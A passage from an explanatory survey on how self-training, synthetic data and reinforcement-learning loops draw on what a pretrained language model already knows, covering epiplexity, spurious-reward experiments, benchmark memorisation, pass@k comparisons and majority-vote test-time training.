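Multiplication is an example of this gap. Multiplying 61 by 53 takes a few steps and gives 3,233. This also produces a factoring problem (find the two primes whose product is 3,233) and its answer, without anyone having to factor anything. Someone who starts from 3,233 and tries the primes in order fails fifteen times before reaching 53. With two primes of 300 digits each, a laptop can compute the product in a fraction of a second, but no known method would let ordinary computers recover the primes within a lifetime. Yet the pair of primes and their product contain the same information in the sense of the inequality, because each determines the other.

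A program that multiplies random primes can therefore write correct factoring exercises for as long as it runs, without a person or a stronger model. The exercises may still teach a learner little. With small primes, a learner can find regularities. For instance, if a product of two primes above 5 ends in 3, the primes must end in 1 and 3 or in 7 and 9. With very large primes, the answers are just as correct, but as far as anyone knows, a learner would find almost nothing in them that helped with the next exercise.

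Contingent facts can also follow from one another. If one page in the training data puts the number of households in a town at 4,000 and another puts the average household at 2.5 people, a model can work out a population of 10,000 that no page states. Training on that result would make it available without the calculation. The inequality allows this because it limits the model to the information in the data, and a model can usually use only part of that information.

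*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for self-training without a prompt, teacher, verifier or reward. Base models generated text, and models were then fine-tuned on it. A model could improve this way, and its own text helped it most. Text from a related model also worked better than text from a stronger model with a different training history. If the gains had come from new information in the text, the stronger model should have been the better source. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the training amplifies what a model already knows, so a test score can rise while the information in the weights stays the same or falls.

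AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner case of learning from rules alone because it had no human records to amplify. Silver and colleagues report that during training it discovered several standard corner sequences used by professional Go players, and later came to prefer previously unknown variants. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Enough play could uncover all these patterns because they follow from the rules, but it could not reveal facts that don't, such as who won a particular tournament in 1950.

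### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information that accounts for the amount of computation required. It builds on an older idea, the minimum description length. To send a dataset in as few bits as possible, one can first send a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, then use those probabilities to encode the actual data. If the program gives the data probability P, encoding them takes log₂(1/P) bits. A longer program reduces the total number of bits only if it shortens the encoded data by more than its own extra length.

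Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T, and consider only programs that can do their work within it. Let P\* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where X is now the dataset, |P| is the program's length in bits, and E stands for the average over the datasets that the source might produce. The epiplexity of X is the length of the winning program, S_T(X) = |P\*|. The rest of the message, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the structure that a learner with this much computing can find, and time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to it.

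A program that treats a coin as fair needs a million bits to encode a million tosses. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a program that specifies the bias is perhaps a few dozen bits longer but needs only about 469,000 bits for the data. The tosses thus have a few dozen bits of structure and a great deal of randomness. A large collection of English prose has much more structure. A program that captures its spelling, grammar and common knowledge has to be long, but it shortens the encoding of the data by more than its own length.

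The time limit matters most for data that a computer has generated. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long sequence that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time could describe a million-bit sequence by its 128-bit key and a short program, but one with limited time cannot find the key and needs nearly a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of such a generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. So a fixed procedure can create information for a limited observer, although here it is useless noise.

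The same reasoning explains where AlphaZero's knowledge of chess came from. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. A short program could also describe perfect play, by following every line to the end of the game and choosing the best, but no real machine can carry this out. A player with limited computing power has to rely on patterns instead, and it has to store a great many of them. On this account, the network's knowledge comes from the computation, even though the rules already implied all of it.

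Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how much worse the network predicted each batch of data when it first saw it than the finished network would:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)],

where Zᵢ is the batch at step i, Pᵢ is the network at that step, and P_M is the final network. On a graph, this is the area between the falling loss curve and its final level. If four batches cost 8, 5, 4 and 3 bits in turn, and the finished network would need 3 bits for each, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 8 bits. Random data give an area of zero because the loss never falls. Very simple data give a small one because it falls almost at once.

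The more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. It is two to ten times slower. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but when Finzi and colleagues compared datasets, the two methods ranked them in broadly the same order.

### Experiments on information from computation

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation can create learnable structure. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A rule, one of 256 possible, sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained networks of the type used in language models to predict the last row from the first. They then estimated the information in 100 million tokens of output for each of three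 rules.

| Rule | Behaviour of the row | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Simple and periodic | Falls quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Hardly falls | Almost none | As high as possible |
| 54 | Patterns that move and collide | Falls slowly and keeps falling | High | Medium |

Under rule 15 each cell takes the opposite value of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the row is the first one shifted by 48 places. The three programs are almost the same length and used the same amount of computation. By the classical measures none of them added information, since the first row and the rule completely determine the last row. For a network with limited computing power, rule 15 produced a trivial pattern, another rule produced noise, and only rule 54 produced substantial structure to learn. Computation alone therefore does not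 guarantee that a loop generating its own data will produce structure.

A second experiment was closer to the factoring problem. The researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the network. With h cells hidden, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows, and the network's loss settled at h bits, the lowest value possible. The training needed to reach this loss grew exponentially with h, as if the network had learned to try every possibility and eliminate those that didn't fit. Epiplexity also grew with h. The network had therefore learned to infer hidden cells, which the program that produced its data never had to do.

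The result also held in a version that did not depend on brute force. The data were sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and each network was given all, part or none of the table of probabilities that had generated them. Networks that had to use part of the table and infer the rest from the sequence acquired more structure than networks given the whole table or none of it.

Structure can also disappear when a learner gets more computing. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predicted the last row directly with networks that wrote out intermediate rows. With modest computing, direct prediction worked better, and epiplexity rose as the networks apparently learned more about the moving patterns. With enough computing, writing out the steps worked better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply because the short rule was enough for a network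 that could apply it repeatedly. The researchers consider this case unusual and expect that more computing normally reveals more structure in natural data.

Such structure matters for training if it helps with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the board first. Working out the board from the moves is simple, but recovering the moves from the board is hard, and the board-first format had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples of each new task, networks trained on the board-first format did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the better position.

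So the extra structure helped on one task and made little difference on the other. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure is about, and does not guarantee better performance on any given task. A network might learn a great deal about rule 54 and be no better at writing letters. The measure also doesn't depend on truth, so worked examples in a consistent but false arithmetic could have as much structure as examples in real arithmetic.

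In samples of equal size, human text from the web had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games, while more than 99% of the information in a set of small images was random. This is consistent with training on text carrying over to so many tasks, but three datasets are thin evidence for the link.

Researchers have begun to use epiplexity to choose or generate training data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither way of estimating it gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that training could optimise directly. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) addresses this by forecasting how the loss on each kind of data will fall. It also rewards a generator of synthetic data according to how fast the learner's epiplexity grows, and reports better results than earlier methods. Such a reward can steer a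 generator away from trivial exercises and noise, but it does not measure whether the content is correct.

### How many bits a check can add

An outside check can tell a model whether its content is correct, but it does so in small amounts. A signal cannot reveal more about X than the signal itself contains. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

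which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. It is 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and only 0.011 bits at p = 0.001. A success at p = 0.001 is worth about 10 bits when it comes, but it comes once in a thousand attempts. A check that picks the best of k candidates adds at most log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for a pair of replies and 4 bits for a group of 16.

These limits don't depend on how long the candidates are. A fifty-line proof contains far more than one bit, but the model wrote all of it before Lean accepted it, so the check added only the information that the proof was correct.

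AlphaGo Zero's first training run produced 4.9 million games. At most one bit per game, the results contained no more than 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, which raises the maximum to about 3.6 megabytes. The real amounts must have been lower, since many games would have provided much the same information. The larger network nevertheless won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program with the same basic algorithm that had also used human games and hand-designed features.

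The network learned from the search's move probabilities as well as from the game results. The first run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion training examples. Each example included the game's result and the search's probabilities for up to 362 possible moves, counting a pass. In a game of 200 moves, all 200 positions share the one bit of the result, whereas the search gives each position its own target. If 1,100 of the search's 1,600 simulations go to a move that saves a group of stones, and 40 go to a move that loses it, the network learns to prefer the first move in that position.

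A reasoner with unlimited computing power who knew the rules, the weights and the random numbers would learn nothing from the search probabilities or the result of the game. For the network, the search probabilities are more useful than the result because they condense up to 1,600 evaluations into a target that it can learn to approximate in one. They also depend much less on blunders later in the game. Finzi and colleagues did not measure the epiplexity of these targets, but the network played much better with search than without it, which suggests that it still had a great deal to learn from them.

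If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts earned a simple pass or fail, the same count gives at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, slightly more than the results of AlphaGo Zero's first run provided. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no tree search to turn those bits into a separate target for every step of the reasoning, but it started from a pretrained base model.

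## What the pretrained model already contains

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R-Zero and most other training loops with "zero" in their names start from a base model. If their initial signal comes from pretraining, it comes from the people who wrote the pretraining text.

If this claim is right, the same loop should work on some base models and fail on others, depending on their pretraining. A reward that contains no information about right answers might still raise scores, because training could bring out something the model already has. And a trained model should solve few problems that its base model couldn't solve in a large number of attempts. A loop that produced similar gains from any starting model, or reached the same skill from random weights, would count against the claim. Solutions that no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would produce would show that a loop can begin with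 human records and go beyond them.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how bad a reward can be and still improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with Group Relative Policy Optimization and five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

| An output earns a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
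|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| a simulated coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Rewarding outputs by coin flip, regardless of their content, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding them at random 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time had similar effects at different speeds, while never rewarding them had no effect.

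Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers can still reward largely sound reasoning, because many of those answers were close to the right ones. An output also had to end in a readable answer to earn the reward.

Outside the Qwen family, these rewards mostly failed. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when the reward was based on true answers, and Meta's Llama models barely improved or got worse under the spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods, rewarding agreement with a majority vote and training on a single solved problem. Both improved Qwen models but often had no effect on the others. Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero also produced smaller gains on a Llama model than on Qwen models.

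Training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python. Before this training, the model wrote a program in 65% of its answers and predicted the output, because it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under the random reward, the share of answers with Python eventually reached 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

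Models differ in how often they write Python to solve problems and in whether it helps them. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also wrote Python most of the time but did better without it, and nearly all its improvement came from problems where it stopped writing Python. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never wrote Python. When Shao and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

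Python cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, rewarding boxes stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before. They suspect that other habits of the model, such as repeating itself less, also matter.

The low starting score also accounts for part of the gain. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% over its default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, like the others, the irrelevant prompt did almost as much as the random reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that before anyone claims reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform the original with good prompting, which requires no training.

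### How noise could push in one direction

A random reward should leave a model roughly where it started. Even if most of the rewarded answers are right, this shouldn't favour right answers on average, because most of the penalised answers are right too and the advantages in a group always average zero.

Shao and colleagues trace the direction to clipping, a safeguard in the training rule. Training collects a batch of outputs and then updates the weights several times from it. For each token, let r be its current probability divided by its probability when the batch was collected. The rule maximises

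min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the advantage and clip keeps r within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. After a fall of more than 20%, the reverse holds. If the advantages are random, the pushes cancel on average inside the limits, and outside them the net push is back towards the old probability.

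The upper limit has no effect on a token that is already very likely. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, whose upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so the net push is upwards. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and both apply. Over hundreds of steps, the rule could therefore make likely tokens likelier whatever the reward is.

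When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. But the runs without clipping were erratic, and some improved by chance. The first version of their paper did not settle the exact mechanism, while the 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, copied the settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because with a random reward the ordinary part is noise, and a much smaller correction could still outweigh it by always pointing the same way. But the two groups' runs conflict,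 and results vary so much from run to run that neither group's result is conclusive.

### Test problems in the training data

Wu and colleagues explain the gains more simply, arguing that the test problems were already in Qwen2.5's training data. They gave models the beginning of a benchmark problem to complete. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the problem, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different problem.

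This table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The benchmarks in the last two rows are newer than the models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Mathematical skill cannot explain the MATH-500 result, because it does not supply the missing half of a question.

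To find out what random rewards do without memorised problems, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. They called the result RandomCalculation. The answers often have many decimal places, and a model that has to match them exactly almost never earns a reward. They therefore gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

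where a is the model's answer and b the true one (a tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero). If the true answer is 200 and the model gives 200.5, it earns about 0.75.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Each problem required five calculation steps in one experiment and ten in another. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and led to no reliable improvement. Performance collapsed when the researchers rewarded errors and penalised correct answers.

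RandomCalculation is uncontaminated, but it also differs from MATH-500 in that its problems are pure arithmetic and the model is much less sure of its answers. Wu and colleagues' reasoning about clipping implies that random rewards should have little effect when the typical token has a probability near 0.5, whether or not the model has memorised anything. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of memorisation from that of confidence. On AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found that rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage and that the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, but this comparison has a similar weakness because the problems are hard as well as new.

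The best evidence for memory comes from studying the model's internals. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that under spurious rewards the model got better at predicting its answers but worse at predicting the question, as one would expect if it were recalling answers without working them out. The researchers found that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and later layers adapt to it. When they weakened this pathway, the gains on previously seen questions shrank, while performance on fresh questions hardly changed. This shows that memorised answers caused at least some of the gains.

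Chen and colleagues doubt that memory is the main cause. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a much stronger model than the Llama models that had failed, on random rewards without clipping. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the run broke down. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the test too, did not improve as much. On this account, the model's strength matters most, because random labels do less harm when 14 of 16 answers are right than when eight are.

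The formula behind this argument explains why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. For a group of G answers of which n are right, the expected harm is n(G − n)/G, or 1.75 in the first case and 4 in the second. But n(G − n)/G is also the total signal that true labels would have given, so a random reward loses all of that signal on average in both cases. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the original Llama model and the teacher of their distilled model both show signs of exposure to MATH-500.

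The explanations are partly compatible. Clipping could explain how random rewards push the model in a consistent direction, while the Python habit and the memorised answers could explain what that push brings out. The strength of the starting model would help to explain why a distilled Llama improves when the ordinary one doesn't. *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis from October 2026, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. All the accounts trace the gains to what was in the weights before the loop began, because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

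This makes many results from "zero data" loops harder to interpret. R-Zero uses mainly Qwen3 models, in which Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation. A gain on an old benchmark could come from the loop's own reward, from a better habit or from remembered answers. Remembered answers are human labels that entered through pretraining. Running the same loop with a random reward, or testing on problems newer than the model, would help distinguish these cases.

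### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Correct rewards improved the model more than random ones did, especially on clean problems. The model might have gained new abilities from this extra improvement, or it might only have become more reliable at things it could already do sometimes.

The usual way to separate these is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes n attempts, of which c are correct, the estimate is

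pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45. Average pass@256 falls from almost 1 to 0.5, because the base model would nearly always solve B at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model is more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems.

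In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they used the correct answers to 2,000 competition problems to train Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on 821 others.

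| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts fell slightly. After step 150, most of the improvement was limited to the training problems. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave much the same result, and with each, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if the base model limits what these methods can achieve, they are still far from that limit.

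The same pattern appears in individual problems. On AIME 2024, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved all of those and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

When k is large, a model can score well by guessing. For an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems the base model solved and four of the six the trained model solved. This sample is small. The programming results are more convincing because guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.

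By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from a stronger teacher's reasoning, beat its base model at every k. A teacher can supply solutions that the student would never have produced, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce the student's own attempts. Yue and colleagues add that pretraining makes the first rewards possible but also limits the model, because nearly everything the model tries resembles what it learned in pretraining.

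One objection is that 450 steps are too few, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Yue and colleagues found that 32 attempts per question preserved slightly more pass@k than eight did, and they leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposing side in its full title, which adds "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum, or sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, could plausibly help a model surpass its base model for the same reason that easier variants helped AlphaProof.

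Some evidence also suggests that training with correct rewards can improve a model more than repeated attempts would. On RandomCalculation, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Wu and colleagues think it learned to combine single steps it already performed well into longer calculations. However, 16 attempts is a much weaker test than 256, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass even that. AlphaProof is a stronger example, since its earlier versions could not match the final one even with far more search.

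The two sides may partly disagree about when an increase in reliability counts as a new ability. If a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but few people would say it could solve the problem. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore produce what is, for practical purposes, a new ability.

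A decisive experiment would need problems written after pretraining, with a check that guesses can't pass. The base model would have to fail many thousands of attempts at each problem, because a solution it finds once in a thousand attempts could easily fail to appear in the first thousand. Training would then run for thousands of steps on other problems, alongside a control run with random rewards. If only the run with true rewards led to regular success on the held-out problems, reinforcement learning would have added an ability for practical purposes. If neither run did, even after long training on a good curriculum, it would seem much more likely that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

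### What pretraining supplies

The first round of a language-model loop depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Most basically, it learned language, which it needs to understand a problem and write down a solution. It also learned the formats in which people pose and answer questions. Yue and colleagues gave base models no examples to copy, and the outputs were often badly formatted or nonsensical, but with enough attempts the models still produced correct answers in the right format.

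Pretraining also gives a model ways of solving problems, such as using Python and checking its work. On an AIME problem about the 900 residents of a town, the base model Qwen2.5-7B derived an equation that gave a negative number of people owning four particular things. It wrote that this was impossible, tried a different approach, failed again, and got the correct answer, 73, on the third attempt. The model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, which researchers often credit for this sort of self-correction.

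With these in place, the model succeeds some of the time. Qwen2.5-7B solved the competition problems in 9.9% of attempts, which gives a checker plenty of correct answers to pick out. A loop without a checker starts with the same mixture of right and wrong answers, but has to tell them apart by some property of the answers, such as how often the model repeats them or how confidently it gives them.

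## A model's own confidence, agreement and checks as reward

Training loops that run without outside judgement are older than language models. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, described a program that learned to tell which meaning an ambiguous word has in a sentence, using text in which nobody had marked the meanings.

### Growth from a few seed words

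The word "plant", for example, can mean a living thing or a factory. A person picks one seed word to signal each meaning, such as "life" for the first and "manufacturing" for the second. The program labels each "plant" near "life" as a living thing and each "plant" near "manufacturing" as a factory. This labels only a small share of the cases.

The program then looks for other neighbours that go with each label, and scores a neighbour by

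log [P(living thing | neighbour) / P(factory | neighbour)].

If "species" occurs near 40 of the labelled cases, and 39 of those are living things, the ratio is 39 to 1 and "species" is a strong clue. The program ranks its clues by strength, labels each remaining case by the strongest clue that applies, and leaves doubtful cases unlabelled. It then finds new clues in the newly labelled cases and uses them to label more, repeating this until the labels stop changing. By then other clues may rank above the original seeds.

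The method relies on two regularities. A word tends to keep one meaning beside a particular neighbour, and one meaning throughout a document. If the program has labelled two uses of "plant" in a document with high confidence, it can give a third use there the same label and learn new clues from the words around it. Yarowsky reports accuracy above 96%, rivalling that of programs trained on hand-labelled text.

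A person chose the seeds, which are the initial signal. Yarowsky also supplied the two regularities, and the text came from human records. The loop spreads this information to thousands of cases but has no way to check it. A seed that occurs with both meanings would mislabel cases in the first round, and the loop would then learn later clues from those wrong labels.

Later methods replaced the seeds with a partly trained classifier. Pseudo-labelling, which Lee described in 2013, uses the classifier's most confident guesses on unlabelled examples as training labels. Entropy minimisation, from Grandvalet and Bengio in 2004, trains the classifier to be more certain about unlabelled examples without first assigning them labels. A prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and one of 95% to 5% has 0.29 bits, so training favours the second. Both methods assume that examples of one class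 lie close together, with few examples near the boundary between classes. If a cluster starts on the wrong side of the boundary, both methods will make the classifier more certain of the error.

### Agreement between answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied the same idea to language models. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model trains on the questions of the test it is about to take, without the answers. The model attempts each question 64 times. If y is the most common answer, an attempt with answer ŷ earns

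R(ŷ, y) = 1 if ŷ = y, and 0 otherwise.

R-Zero's Solver learns from the same kind of vote. Zuo and colleagues then trained on 32 of the 64 attempts with Group Relative Policy Optimization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Qwen models' scores on these tests are suspect because of memorised problems, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. However, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

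A vote helps only where the right answer is already ahead. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability 0.6. The majority of five independent attempts is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

So voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If the model is right 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%. With 25 attempts the two figures become 85% and 15%, and with 101 attempts about 98% and 2%. Each round of training on the vote then makes the leading answer more common, whether or not it is correct, so that answer starts the next vote with a larger lead.

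Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways such a vote can go wrong. The model's favourite answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to miss the favourite. For two answers and an odd number of attempts m, they prove that the second has a probability of at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

where ρ is the chance that one attempt is right. More attempts shrink this error quickly and do nothing about the first. They built a training method that makes smaller updates when the vote is split, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But as they point out, a wrong favourite with a large lead looks exactly like a reliable answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the result with a wrong answer whose share of the vote grows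 from round to round, and corrects it with a check by an outside tool. That works because the tool brings in information the vote doesn't have.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. On AIME 2024, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's output, so an answer with a fifth of the votes could easily come first. Even so, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start of training.

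Zuo and colleagues explain the gains partly by what they call "lucky hits". When the vote picks a wrong answer, most of the other attempts are wrong too, and they correctly receive zero. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards for individual attempts matched what an answer key would have given. This figure overstates how useful the signal is. Suppose three of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other 13 give 13 different wrong answers. The rewards are correct for 13 of 16 attempts, or 81%. But the three that agree get an advantage of about +2.1 each and the rest about −0.5, so training reinforces only a wrong answer. The useful signal must therefore come mainly from the questions on which the vote was right.

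Simple entrenchment does not explain another result as easily. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points higher on the AMC, another school mathematics competition, than a vote among 16 of its original answers would have. The vote itself also became more accurate during training, so the leading answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions. The arithmetic above treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on a question where the right answer already leads can therefore strengthen a method that the model also needs for a question where a wrong answer leads.

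### Confidence in a single answer

A vote needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Other rewards look only at the probabilities the model assigned while it wrote one output. Self-certainty compares each of the model's next-token predictions with a uniform distribution U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ D_KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎)).

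Here x is the question, y the output, |y| its length in tokens, and π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) the model's prediction for token t given everything before it. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a prediction of 0.25 for each gives a reward of 0. Predicting 0.7 for one token and 0.1 for each of the others gives 0.43, and predicting 0.97 for one and 0.01 for each of the others gives 2.08 (with natural logarithms). The reward is computed without the correct answer, so it can help only if the model tends to be surer of its tokens when its reasoning is sound.

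Other formulas reward the probability of the whole output, the average log-probability of its tokens, or low entropy in the predictions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* argues that these rewards and the vote all ultimately sharpen the model's initial distribution by moving probability onto outputs that were already likely.

The proof is for the vote. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, β times the divergence from a reference model, which discourages large changes. If one round of training reached the best possible trade-off, the share p of outputs that end in the leading answer would become

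p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting share of 40%, its share rises to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% over the first four rounds. This happens whether or not the answer is right. In the limit, every output ends in the answer that led at the start, and the different ways of reaching that answer keep their original proportions.

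The theorem's two stated assumptions are that the leading answer stays the same throughout and that every update makes at least some minimum progress towards the optimum. The researchers tested both on four problems from MATH-500, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 attempts per step. The leading answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the attempts rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

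The derivation also measures each round's penalty from the newest version of the model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the share in the example would stop at 64%. The TTRL results show that the first assumption fails for some questions when a model trains on many at once. The theorem therefore describes well what happens to an isolated question, but experiments are needed to find out what happens to a model trained on thousands.

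### Rise, fall and the size of the dataset

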